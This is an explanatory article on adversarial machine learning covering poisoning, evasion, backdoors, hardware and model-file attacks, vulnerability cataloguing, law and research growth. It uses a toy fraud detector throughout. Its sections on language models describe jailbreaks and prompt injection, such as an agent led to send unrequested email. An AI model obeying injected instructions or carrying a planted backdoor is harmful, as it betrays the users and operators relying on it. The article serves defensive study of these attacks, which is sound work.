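# Adversarial machine learning: attacks on the hardware, software, workflows and supply chains of AI systems

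## What is adversarial machine learning?

Adversarial machine learning is the study and practice of attacking and defending systems that learn from data, such as spam filters, face-recognition gates, chatbots and programs that screen card payments. Their behaviour comes mostly from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer, which gives attackers openings that ordinary software does not have. An attacker can plant bad examples before the system goes into service, feed it misleading inputs afterwards, or query it repeatedly to work out what it learned. An inaccurate model concerns the field only when someone is trying to make it fail.

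Security bodies agree on that much, but they disagree about the field's scope, particularly whether it includes attacks on the chips, files and suppliers behind a model. This disagreement has practical consequences and is hard to follow without knowing how people build and run these systems.

### Models and training

Queen's University Belfast's *Study of research and guidance on the cyber security of AI* describes machine learning as the field of statistical algorithms that learn tasks from data instead of following explicit instructions. The learning process produces a model, which is a mathematical function whose parameters, or weights, are numbers set during learning. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into fixed categories, such as "fraud" and "genuine".

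Fraud detection appears among the common uses of machine learning in CyBOK's *Security and Privacy of AI* (2023), a guide from the Cyber Security Body of Knowledge project. Real detectors weigh many features of a payment. A toy version needs only two: the amount *a*, in hundreds of dollars, and a number *f* that is 1 if the merchant is abroad and 0 if not. The model computes a score:

z = 0.5a + 2f − 4

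The parameters are 0.5, 2 and −4. A standard formula, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), then turns the score, z, into a probability of fraud, p. The bank blocks any payment for which p is above 0.5. A payment of $600 abroad has a score of 1 and a probability of 0.73, so the bank blocks it.

The bank sets those three parameters by training the model on a large file of past payments, each labelled "fraud" or "genuine". The parameters start at arbitrary values. A training program runs the model on each payment and computes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output was. The usual loss here is −ln(p) for a payment that was fraud and −ln(1 − p) for a genuine one. For the $600 payment, the loss is 0.31 if the label is "fraud" and 1.31 if it is "genuine". The program adjusts the parameters to make the average loss as small as possible.

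The program searches using the gradient, a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if only that parameter increased slightly. The program moves every parameter a short step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with other payments. For the $600 payment with the label "fraud", the slope for the weight on the amount is (p − 1) × a, or about −1.6. Because the slope is negative, increasing the weight lowers the loss, so with a step size of 0.01 the program raises the weight from 0.5 to 0.516. Once it has adjusted the other two parameters the same way, the model gives that payment a 75% chance of being fraud, up from 73%. The same principle applies to large models, which have billions of parameters instead of three.

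An attacker who can change the labels can change the parameters. If the same payment had carried the label "genuine", the weight on the amount would have dropped to 0.456. The wrong label moves the weight almost three times as far as the right one because the model had given the right label a fairly high probability, so the wrong one produces a large loss. This is a small example of data poisoning, which means corrupting training data so that the resulting model misbehaves.

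A thief can trick the finished model in a different way. The model assesses payments using only three numbers that worked on past payments. If the thief splits the $600 into two payments of $300, each gets a probability of 0.38, and both go through. This is called evasion, which means misleading a trained model by altering its input at the time of use. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and the change is called a perturbation. In images, the perturbation can be too faint for a person to notice.

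### Language models and agents

A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the typical stages of training. Developers first pre-train the model on a huge quantity of mixed-quality internet text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller and more specific dataset, in this case good answers to sample requests. Next, people compare pairs of outputs, and the developers train a separate reward model to predict which outputs people prefer. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model to produce text that scores well with the reward model.

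The later stages of training are supposed to make the model useful and discourage harmful answers. They also create a target, because an attacker may want only the answers that fine-tuning suppressed. A prompt that gets those answers is called a jailbreak.

Developers seldom release a model to the public on its own. They usually build an application that puts a system prompt, a block of instructions about the model's job, before the user's text. The application may also fetch documents from a database or the web and add them to the text, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. An agent is software that prompts a language model, treats the output as a choice of tool and its inputs, runs the tool, and puts the result into the next prompt. The tools might be a web browser, an email account or a terminal that executes code.

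Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of these applications to a design in which instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. The system prompt, the user's question and the contents of a web page all arrive as text, and no hard barrier separates the parts the model should obey from the rest. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text where the model will read it, to change what the model does. A chatbot may then give a wrong answer, and an agent may send an email that the user never asked for.

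### From first data to retirement

Training is one stage in a model's lifecycle. For the fraud detector, the bank first collects payment records and labels them, mostly using customers' complaints. Its engineers clean the data, choose the form of the model and train it, usually with open-source software and often on rented chips. They test the model on records they kept out of training. Then they save it as a model artifact, the file or files used to store and share a trained model. A service loads the artifact and scores live payments. Fraud changes, so the bank retrains the model on recent records every few weeks. Eventually the bank retires the model and has to dispose of the data, the files and the logs.

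*Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), covers the same stages, from the decisions before development to the end of life. NCSC staff arrived at the principles by red teaming a generic machine learning workflow, which means going through it as an attacker would. They included retirement because an attacker can still learn something from an old model. They also singled out continual learning, in which a system keeps updating itself on new data after release, as a stage with its own risks.

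A single organisation rarely does all of this work. Vassilev and colleagues note that with generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content, different parties often collect the data, train the model, host it and build the application. Much of the data comes from websites that none of these parties owns, and there is far too much of it to inspect by hand. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens of training text. A system's supply chain is all the outside data, models, software, services and hardware that go into it.

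### The parts of a threat model

Whether a model is secure can be judged only against a specified attacker. A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and when the attack takes place.

Attackers' goals correspond to the three properties that security engineers try to protect in any computer system. An attack on integrity makes the system produce wrong outputs that suit the attacker, such as an approval for a stolen card. An attack on availability stops other people from getting timely use of the system. For example, an energy-latency attack uses inputs that make the model compute for much longer than normal. A thief could use this to get a payment approved if the bank approves payments by default whenever the detector is slow to respond. An attack on confidentiality extracts secrets about the training data, such as whether it included a particular person's record,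 or about the model itself. Vassilev and colleagues classify both kinds as attacks on "privacy", which they say is the custom in this field.

For generative systems, the taxonomy adds a fourth goal, misuse enablement, in which the attacker wants to get around the owner's restrictions on the system's use. This category is not yet settled. The previous edition, NIST (2024), instead listed "abuse violations", in which an attacker turns a system from its intended use to the attacker's own ends, such as fraud or spreading malware. That is a rather different idea, because a hidden instruction that makes an email assistant send out scams is abuse in the 2024 sense even if it breaks no restriction on what the model may write.

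Capability means what the attacker can access or change. This may be part of the training data, the parameters, the source code of the learning algorithm or the inputs at the time of use. Many attackers have only query access, which lets them send inputs and read the answers. Attackers of language models may also have what Vassilev and colleagues call resource control, the ability to edit a document or web page that the model will later process. Small differences in capability can change the method an attacker needs. For example, someone who can add training examples but cannot choose their labels needs a method called clean-label poisoning.

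Attackers' knowledge of a system ranges from complete to almost none. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the model's design and training data. A black-box attacker has the public interface and little or no other information. A gray-box attacker falls anywhere between the two, for instance knowing the model's design but not its weights. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but researchers assume it because a defence that survives the best-informed attacker should survive the rest. Owners often reveal useful information themselves. The NCSC warned in its 2022 principles that if a company discloses that it built on a public model, an attacker can practise on that model first.

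Attacks usually happen during either training or deployment. Poisoning happens during training, while evasion and most theft of information happen during deployment. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal, called the trigger, is present. Backdoor attacks involve both stages, because the attacker has to put the behaviour into the model during training and then present the trigger during deployment.

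### Four ways into a fraud detector

A gang that wants its stolen cards to work could attack the hardware, software, workflow or supply chain of the bank's detector.

If the bank rents computing from a cloud company, another customer's program could be running on the same machine. In a Rowhammer attack, a program causes errors in memory chips and uses them to infer what neighbouring memory cells hold. Vassilev and colleagues cite work that used Rowhammer to extract details of a neural network with a program that needed no special privileges. The gang's immediate goal here is to breach confidentiality. With a good copy of the detector, it can test payments in private until it finds some that pass, and then commit the fraud.

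The detector's software loads the model from a file whenever it restarts. Some file formats can hold code as well as weights, and an unsafe loader will run that code. If the gang can replace the file, it can run its own code on the bank's server. The gang doesn't need to know anything about the model and can leave the weights unchanged.

The workflow is vulnerable through its labels. Suppose the bank labels a payment "genuine" if nobody complains within sixty days. The gang takes out cards in its own members' names and makes hundreds of purchases in the pattern it plans to use later, such as mid-sized payments late at night to one group of foreign shops. If the gang owns the shops, it gets most of the money back. The members don't complain, so the bank labels the payments "genuine", and the next retraining makes the detector more tolerant of that pattern. This attack on integrity, which doesn't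 require breaking into any system, is called data poisoning.

If the bank buys a ready-made model and fine-tunes it on its own records, it can also be attacked through its supply chain. A corrupt employee of the vendor could train in a backdoor that makes the model approve any payment ending in 37 cents to a certain type of merchant. The bank's tests would very likely miss the backdoor, because few test payments would meet both conditions. Fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove backdoors either. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors in pre-trained models persisted after fine-tuning.

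### Where the field stops

Are all four of these adversarial machine learning? It depends on whose definition one uses.

The broadest definition comes from guidelines for AI developers that the UK and partner countries issued in November 2023. They define adversarial machine learning as exploiting fundamental vulnerabilities in machine learning components, including "hardware, software, workflows and supply chains". The effects they describe are changes to a model's performance, unauthorised actions by users, and the extraction of sensitive information about the model. The NCSC's *Machine learning principles*, a later edition of the 2022 principles, helps to underpin the guidelines.

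In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues define adversarial machine learning more narrowly, as attacks that "exploit the statistical, data-based nature" of machine learning systems. AI systems also face attacks that look more like traditional hacking, including attacks on the platforms they run on, but Vassilev and colleagues leave those to traditional cybersecurity. They call all supply-chain risks critical, but include only those that depend on the statistical properties of learning, chiefly poisoned data and poisoned models.

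The NCSC published a further definition in 2026. According to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*, it covers attacks that exploit vulnerabilities specific to a model's architecture, training or operation. The NCSC sorts these attacks into seven classes. Three corrupt the model through poisoned training data, malicious training or manipulation of the saved artifact. Two others are input manipulation and attacks on the hardware. The last two, characterisation and inversion, extract information from a model.

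The NCSC maps the classes to eight goals an attacker might have, including reconnaissance, wasting resources, embedding hidden behaviour and gaining wider access to a system. Like NIST, it requires something specific to machine learning, but it has separate classes for files and hardware.

None of these bodies ruled on the gang's exact methods. The three wordings would apply to those methods roughly as follows, with a stolen password added for contrast.

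| Attack on the fraud detector | 2023 guidelines | Vassilev and colleagues | NCSC in 2026, per Digital Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting one payment into two | Included | Included | Included (input manipulation) |
| Planting purchases before retraining | Included | Included | Included (data poisoning) |
| Backdoor from the model's vendor | Included | Included | Included (malicious training) |
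| Reading the weights through memory errors | Included | Included, as model extraction | Included (hardware attacks) |
| Program hidden in the model file | Included | Doubtful | Probably included (artifact manipulation) |
| Stolen password to the bank's server | Doubtful | Excluded | Excluded |

A program hidden in a model file is hard to classify. It runs when the server opens the file, much as a malicious spreadsheet does, and it does not depend on the statistics of learning or on any flaw in the weights. By the plain wording of NIST's definition, it is therefore a platform attack and out of scope. But the taxonomy does not apply this distinction consistently. In their passages on model poisoning, Vassilev and colleagues include suppliers who add malicious code to a model, and they list control of source code among the attacker's capabilities. They also include Rowhammer because it extracts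 a model, although memory errors are no more statistical than a hidden program. Hidden programs run through deserialization vulnerabilities, which are flaws in how software turns a stored file back into working objects. The 2024 edition had a heading for these vulnerabilities under supply-chain attacks, but the 2025 edition does not.

A decent argument for the narrow definition is that the remedies differ. A bank can scan a model file for executable code with fairly ordinary security tools, but the scan won't detect a backdoor, which consists only of numbers in the model's weights. Vassilev and colleagues also note that scanning model files helps with some supply-chain risks, but that finding a poisoned model takes new methods. A researcher working on those methods has good reason to exclude programs hidden in model files from the subject.

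A narrow definition is risky for the bank, because its data scientists may assume that malicious files are the security team's job, while the security team assumes that anything to do with models is the data scientists' job. The gang will use whichever route is easiest. Vassilev and colleagues take the broad view in practice, although their definition is narrower. They cite studies of real vulnerabilities to argue for defending the full attack surface together, including data and model suppliers, software, networks and storage.

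The choice of definition also affects the number of adversarial machine learning incidents recorded in a year. The total is much higher if it includes malicious model files, because every such file uploaded to a model-sharing site then counts as an incident.

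## How do these attacks differ from conventional cyberattacks?

A conventional cyberattack usually exploits a bug in a program's code or weak access controls. An attacker can get the answer they want from a model even when all the code around it works correctly. This makes the flaw harder to fix and harder to record in the catalogues that security teams rely on, and it makes it less clear whether the attacker has broken a hacking law.

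### A missing check and a wrong score

A buffer overflow is one of the oldest kinds of software attack. Suppose the program that passes payments to the bank's fraud detector sets aside 64 bytes of memory for the merchant's name and copies the name in without checking its length. The gang sends a payment with a 200-byte name. The extra bytes spill into neighbouring memory and overwrite the return address, the location where the processor continues after the copying. The gang chose those bytes so that the processor continues with the gang's own instructions.

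The thief gets $600 past the detector by splitting it into two payments of $300. The program reads the amounts and does the arithmetic correctly. A programmer could check every line of the program and find nothing to correct, because the weakness is in the three numbers that the model learned.

| | Buffer overflow | Misleading input |
|---|---|---|
| Where the flaw lies | A missing length check in the code | The learned weights |
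| Access needed | A way to send the program an over-long name | A way to make a payment |
| Reliability | Usually works on every machine with the same version | Varies with the input, the model and the attacker's knowledge |
| Remedy | A patch that adds the check | Retraining, which may only move the errors |
| Innocent explanation | Very unlikely | Common |

Both attacks arrive as payments, so neither needs a password. But the overflow lets the gang do things no customer can, such as run programs on the server, while the thief who splits a payment does only what a customer can do.

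The difference in reliability is a matter of degree. An overflow can fail on some attempts because operating systems now shuffle the layout of memory. With a fixed classifier, the $300 payment will pass every time until the bank changes the weights, but the thief has to find an amount that works without seeing those weights. Developers usually set language models to pick each token partly at random, so a prompt can fail once and succeed on the next try. Even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If a prompt works 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, sending it 50 times gives a 92% chance of at least one success.

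The remedies differ more sharply. The length check stops every over-long name without affecting honest merchants. To stop the $300 payments, the bank could change the −4 in its formula to −3.4. The model would then block payments abroad above $280 instead of $400, including those of every genuine traveller, and payments at home above $680 instead of $800. The thief would switch to three payments of $200, and all three would pass. Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in real systems, where those optimised only for accuracy tend to be easier to attack and those optimised to resist attack may be less accurate.

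Attacks are also hard to tell from ordinary errors. Nolte and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that a model's outputs can change unexpectedly for adversarial or non-adversarial reasons. For example, live data may have drifted away from the training data. A merchant's name that contains machine instructions is itself evidence of an attack, but a $300 purchase abroad is little evidence of one, and the bank may learn that it was fraudulent only when the cardholder complains. Adding a second program to detect attacks doesn't solve this problem. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result by Florian Tramèr that detecting adversarial examples is equivalent to classifying them robustly, which is the problem the bank already had.

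### Why cryptography has proofs and machine learning doesn't

Security engineers are used to having some components they can trust almost completely, and encryption is the best example. Vassilev and colleagues contrast machine learning with modern cryptography, which often relies on algorithms that experts can prove secure under certain conditions, a property they call information-theoretic security. Strictly speaking, that term applies to only a few schemes, such as the one-time pad, which combines a message with a random key of the same length so that the result could equally well have come from any message of that length. Much of the encryption on the internet has a weaker kind of proof, which shows that anyone who broke it could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe no computer can solve in a reasonable time.

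The contrast still holds after this correction, because widely used learning algorithms have no comparable proof of either kind. One reason is that cryptographers can define exactly what counts as a break. Proving that a model never mistakes a stop sign for something else would require an exact definition of a stop sign, covering every angle, weather condition and bit of graffiti. People train models on examples because they can't write such definitions.

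Some defences also face impossibility results, which are proofs that a defence of a certain kind can't fully work. Vassilev and colleagues cite several:

- Fang and colleagues proved limits on detecting inputs that come from outside the distribution a model was trained on. If the two kinds of input overlap, reliable detection may be impossible.
- Other researchers showed that no detector based on a model can prevent all impermissible outputs.
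- A further result concerns training that makes an unwanted behaviour rarer. As long as the model has any probability of the behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it.

These results are weaker than they may seem, because proving that a prompt exists doesn't give the attacker the prompt, and a defence that fails occasionally can still stop most people. Vassilev and colleagues make a similar point about testing models before release, which can make an attack require more resources than many attackers are willing or able to spend. But a bank can't rely on its detector as it relies on its encryption, and has to plan for the detector being wrong.

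### Recording a flaw that has no patch

The usual procedure for handling a software flaw depends on someone being able to fix it. A researcher reports the flaw to the vendor, the vendor releases a patch, and users install it. Three systems help everyone keep track of flaws. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives each publicly known flaw an identifier, such as one for the missing check in a particular version of the bank's program. Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of mistake, such as failing to check a length. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10, based on factors such as how an attacker reaches the flaw and what damage follows.

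In March 2020 CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, tried to fit adversarial examples into this procedure. It warned in note VU#425163 that an attacker who can influence a model's inputs can force it to make arbitrary misclassifications if it was trained by gradient descent, the step-by-step method that set the fraud detector's weights. CERT/CC called the weakness "a vulnerability in the algorithm". Its examples included eyeglass frames that fool face recognition and stickers on a closed road course that made a Tesla change lanes. Known attacks took from seconds to weeks of computing time on ordinary machines.

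In the note's formal definition, the attacker starts with an input *x* and finds another input *x′*, less than some distance ε away, to which the model gives a different label. CERT/CC allows ε to be "arbitrary". If that means any distance, however small, the claim is too strong. The toy fraud detector gives a $20 payment at home a score of −3.9, and changing the payment by a few cents will not bring the score near zero. The size of the change a real attack needs depends on the model and the input.

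CERT/CC had no good answer for most of the other fields in the note. It notified no vendors, because the flaw is not specific to any one product. It knew of no specific practical solution, and recommended training models on adversarial examples and surrounding them with other defences. It left the CVSS questions blank, so the form shows a base score of 0, the same as for a harmless bug.

Even a diligent scorer would struggle to rate attacks on AI models with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), because the harm from a misclassification depends on what the model is used for. The same image classifier could sort holiday photos or help steer a car. CVSS has a metric for how complex an attack is, but no way to record that it works on, for example, 30% of inputs.

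CVE can include an attack on a model if the attack involves a named product. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) describes how two security researchers evaded Proofpoint's email protection. They copied the underlying model, attacked the copy offline until they knew what would pass, and then wrote emails that got past the real system. According to the paper, the resulting entry, CVE-2019-20634, was the first exploited vulnerability of a machine learning system in the US National Vulnerability Database.

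The chip maker NVIDIA argues that a model itself generally shouldn't get a CVE. It says most CVEs proposed for models describe one of three things: bugs in the surrounding software, which should get the CVE instead; supply-chain problems such as tampered weights, which other mechanisms track better; or statistical behaviours, such as susceptibility to adversarial inputs, which fall outside CVE's definition of a vulnerability and which application designers have to deal with. NVIDIA publishes its own models, so it isn't a neutral party. Its argument is still fairly good, because a CVE is most useful when it prompts people to install a fix, and in these cases there often isn't one.

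The opposing argument relies on a broader definition of a vulnerability as any condition that lets someone violate a security policy. The bank's policy is not to pay thieves, and the split payment violates it. The vendor may be unable to fix the model, but it can change a product that approves payments based only on the model's output.

CWE takes roughly this approach. MITRE, the non-profit organisation that maintains the list, added a view for AI products in version 4.20 (April 2026). MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* has four entries. CWE-1039 covers a product that "does not properly detect or handle" inputs altered to cause a wrong identification, which places the fault as much in the surrounding product as in the model. The other three cover unchecked output from generative AI, prompts that let a language model confuse users' text with the developer's instructions,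 and badly chosen settings for running a generative model. None of the four covers poisoned training data or backdoors.

MITRE admits that the scheme is unfinished. As of version 4.20, it said it was still difficult to separate common attacks on AI from the weaknesses they exploit. A CWE entry has to describe what is wrong with the product, but "data poisoning", for instance, describes what an attacker does. Version 5.0, which MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) announced on 28 October, lets an entry specify the phase of an AI product's lifecycle in which a weakness arises or can be detected. That should make it easier to describe mistakes made before anyone writes the application.

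Vulnerability cataloguing in 2026 still favours AI flaws that look like software bugs. Minutes of the CVE Board describe a draft playbook on when AI flaws should get identifiers. It concentrates on prompt injection and bugs in loading model files, and the working group behind it said that most issues arise in applications, not models. In mid-2026, cve.yack.one's *CWE-1039*, a page in a third-party index, listed three CVEs under the entry for adversarial inputs. One was a flaw that let a logged-in user of an application called Aidex list other users' credentials, which is very different from an attack using an altered image.

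The catalogue is therefore a poor guide to how often attackers exploit models. Researchers have to sort the records themselves to find out. Maugeri (2025) did this in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, using a system of AI agents to label entries from 2021 to 2025 as non-AI, AI supply chain or adversarial AI. The people who assign the identifiers may not have much time to improve the catalogue. Participants at a conference on AI in July 2026 reported that their vulnerability workloads had increased sharply, according to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026).

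### Is misleading a model a computer crime?

The thief with the stolen card commits fraud regardless of what the model does. The case is harder when someone uses their own account to feed a model misleading inputs. Siva Kumar and colleagues examined this case under the main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In their hypothetical, a paying customer of an image-recognition service sends queries and reads the answers. The terms of service, modelled on Google's, forbid reverse engineering and interfering with the service.

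Two parts of the statute matter most. The first prohibits obtaining information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding the access one has. When the paper came out, US appeals courts disagreed about what counted as exceeding access. Four had held that using permitted access for an improper purpose, such as one that breaks the terms of service, could be a crime, while three had required the user to get past a technical barrier. The second part prohibits intentionally causing damage by knowingly sending a program, code or command. Damage includes impairing the integrity or availability of a system or its data.

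On the narrow reading, Siva Kumar and colleagues reached these conclusions:

| Attack | Unauthorised access? | Damage? |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | No | No |
| Copying the model or inferring its training data through queries | No | No |
| Making the model do a different task through special queries | No | Yes |
| Poisoning the training data | No | Yes |
| Tampering with a model in the supply chain | Yes | Possibly |
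| Exploiting a software flaw such as a buffer overflow | Yes | Yes |

The buffer overflow violates both provisions, but the misleading input violates neither. Kendra Albert, a co-author of the paper, told SC Media that attacking a model is "much more like playing Go Fish, than it is like hacking a computer". The attacker sends the model permitted queries and learns from its outputs.

The damage column is less convincing. An attacker who evades a model or makes it do a different task only sends queries, and the stored model stays the same. Siva Kumar and colleagues count making a model do a different task as impairing the system's integrity, but say that evasion only tricks the system into an incorrect response. A prosecutor could argue that a security filter tricked into passing malware is impaired too.

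The Supreme Court settled much of the disagreement about access in 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police officer had searched a police database for money, using a login he was entitled to use. The Court chose the narrow reading, as Siva Kumar and colleagues had predicted. Under that reading, a person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from areas of a computer that are off-limits to them, such as particular files or databases, and a bad motive isn't enough. But the Court left open whether a contract alone can put an area off-limits, so terms of service may still matter.

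Siva Kumar and colleagues thought a narrow reading of the law would improve security, because terms of service deter researchers who test models but not criminals, and because companies that can't rely on the threat of prosecution have more reason to build technical protections. But their analysis predates today's agents. If an attacker plants text that makes an agent fetch files the attacker can't access, the case looks much more like entry into an off-limits area.

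### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They must also resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the companies that provide these systems must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

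This is unusually specific for a law, but a provider can't show that a model resists all adversarial examples, and the article doesn't say what share would be enough. The wording also fits these attacks awkwardly, since it is unclear whether a paying customer who sends a misleading image is an unauthorised third party. The article treats errors and faults separately from attacks, although a provider often can't tell which of them caused a wrong output. Nolte and colleagues identify shortcomings in these provisions and argue for bringing the legal terms closer to those of machine learning research.

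Article 15 doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed it, partly because the technical standards were late. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The bank's credit-scoring model would be covered, but its fraud detector probably wouldn't, because Annex III exempts systems for detecting financial fraud from its entry on credit scoring.

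The regulation also restates that a high-risk system counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general security law for digital products. This applies only to the Article 15 requirements that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers.

### The case for treating them as ordinary intrusions

Many practitioners think that the differences get too much attention. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, argue that conventional attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than the mathematical attacks in research papers. If the gang has used the buffer overflow to get into the bank's server, it can change the −4 in the detector's formula to −40. The model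 will then approve payments of thousands of dollars on a stolen card, and the gang doesn't need to work out which payments the original formula would have approved.

Smith and Ingram add the condition that the attacker already has access to the system. Getting that access may be the hardest part, and someone who sends misleading inputs can skip it. But they are right that the two kinds of attack mix, because an intruder can use conventional methods to pursue a goal specific to AI. In their account, intruders who once wanted higher privileges or a route into the rest of the network may now want to slow a model down, make it less accurate or flood its operators with false alarms.

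MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* contains 17 weaknesses, and 13 of them are general software mistakes, such as missing authorisation checks and unsafe loading of stored data. MITRE says many public reports of AI vulnerabilities ultimately come from mistakes of this kind. This is limited evidence about attackers, because a system built to record software bugs will mostly contain them. It is better evidence about where a security team can make quick progress, since these mistakes have known fixes.

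Standard controls also limit the damage when a model is wrong. CERT/CC recommends placing machine learning tools among other defences, as with any software, and considers this particularly important for security tools because they routinely receive hostile input. The bank could add a rule, in a few lines of ordinary code, that blocks spending of more than $500 abroad on one card in a day without a phone call to its owner. The rule would stop the thief's second $300 payment even though the model still gives it a 38% chance of being fraudulent.

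## How has attack research grown since 2014?

Around 2016 and 2017, researchers posted at least six papers a month on adversarial examples to arXiv, the site where most machine learning papers first appear. By 2026 they were posting well over 200 a month. The first attacks came in 2004, against spam filters, though researchers often treat 2014 as the year the field began.

### Before 2014

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field to 2004. That year, Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features as the toy fraud detector does. They also proposed defending the filter by repeatedly retraining it on simulated attacks. Lowd and Meek studied the same problem soon afterwards.

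The attack disguised "bad" words and added "good" ones, starting with the words with the largest weights so that the email stayed readable. Suppose a filter gives "pills" 3 points, "free" 1 point and "meeting" −2 points, and blocks any email that scores above 0. An email offering free pills scores 4. Misspelling "pills" lowers the score to 1, and adding "meeting" lowers it to −1, so the email gets through after two edits.

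The first poisoning attacks followed within a few years. In 2006, Newsome and colleagues misled a system that learned to recognise computer worms. In 2008, Nelson and colleagues sent a spam filter junk emails full of ordinary words. The filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam and then blocked legitimate mail. By then, Barreno and colleagues had divided attacks into those on training and those on the finished model, and researchers still use this division.

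Stronger attacks defeated the more complex models that some researchers had hoped would be safer. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov tried to get malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector, and their most aggressive method succeeded with only 0.025% of them. Biggio's group suspected that the attack was weak because it was suited to linear classifiers. They built a stronger one that followed the gradient of the model's output, and it beat nonlinear models, including neural networks. Šrndić and Laskov later used the same attack to evade PDF detectors of the kind they had thought robust.

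### Why the 2014 paper got so much attention

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found a similar attack for a different reason. They posted the paper in December 2013 and presented it at a conference in April 2014, which is why it is usually dated to 2014. Biggio and Roli explain that the team wanted to understand what image-recognition networks had learned. The team searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network mislabel it. They expected the object or its background to change noticeably, but the changes were almost invisible.

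The team also found that a perturbation made for one network could fool another trained on different images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) lists another of their results, that the same altered image often fooled networks with different designs. An attacker might therefore not need access to the target model.

These results were more unsettling than the spam attacks because nobody looking at the altered photographs could tell why the network had failed, whereas anyone can see that a spammer has misspelled "pills". Deep networks, which pass data through many layers of calculation, had also recently become the best method for recognising speech and images. Many people concluded that the flaw was unique to deep networks, although linear classifiers have it too.

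Biggio and Roli complain that the newcomers rediscovered much of what earlier researchers knew, such as developing attacks on a substitute model. They also think the newcomers paid too much attention to tiny perturbations. Small changes are useful for studying how sensitive a network is, but a real attacker would usually make whatever change fools the model most reliably.

### Counting the papers

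Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 arXiv papers on the subject in the two years before they wrote. In a 2019 talk, Carlini, a security researcher then at Google, said the total was over 1,000 and growing by more than one paper a day. Carlini also kept a public list of adversarial-example papers on arXiv, which had 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A group at Waseda continued the list and had added 2,806 papers by 1 September 2026.

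Other counts cover more than adversarial examples. Dark Reading's *Expect an Increase in Attacks on AI Systems* reports more than 1,500 arXiv papers on AI security in 2019. Vassilev and colleagues report more than 11,354 arXiv references on adversarial machine learning from 2021 to July 2024.

The largest count of articles on adversarial machine learning comes from the Research Almanac, a database run by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory. The database covers English-language research from 2019 to 2024, according to *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. The Observatory attributes 8,984 of the articles, or 27%, to authors in China, which implies a total of about 33,000 worldwide.

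Converting these totals to monthly averages makes them easier to compare:

| Period | Papers covered | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| About 2016–2017 | Adversarial examples, arXiv (Biggio and Roli) | At least 6 |
| 2019 | Adversarial machine learning (Carlini) | Over 30 |
| 2019 | AI security, arXiv (Dark Reading) | At least 125 |
| 2019 to September 2025 | Adversarial examples, arXiv (Carlini's talk and list) | About 170 |
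| 2021 to July 2024 | Adversarial machine learning, arXiv (Vassilev and colleagues) | About 265 |
| 2019–2024 | Adversarial machine learning, English-language articles (Emerging Technology Observatory) | About 460 |
| September 2025 to August 2026 | Adversarial examples, arXiv (Waseda University) | About 240 |

Judging by the rows on adversarial examples and Carlini's talk, the number of papers published each month rose perhaps fivefold between 2017 and 2019, and about eightfold over the next seven years. The later growth probably came early in that period, because Carlini's list grew by an average of about 170 papers a month, while a steady climb from 30 to 240 would have averaged 135. The latest month in the Waseda list, August 2026, has 226 papers, slightly below the year's average, so the rapid growth seems to be over.

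The Emerging Technology Observatory's figures show that output rose 105% in China and 395% in India from 2019 to 2024, while it fell 9% in the United States. American articles average 43 citations, compared with 26 for Chinese articles and 12 for Indian ones. This comparison somewhat favours the United States, because a larger share of its articles are old enough to have collected citations. *Key trends in global cybersecurity research*, also from the Observatory, reports that cybersecurity research as a whole grew 57% from 2017 to 2022.

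### Why the counts disagree

Much of the difference between the counts comes from their scope. A paper on poisoning a spam filter belongs in a count of adversarial machine learning but not necessarily in a list of adversarial-example papers. The Observatory also includes journal and conference articles that never appeared on arXiv.

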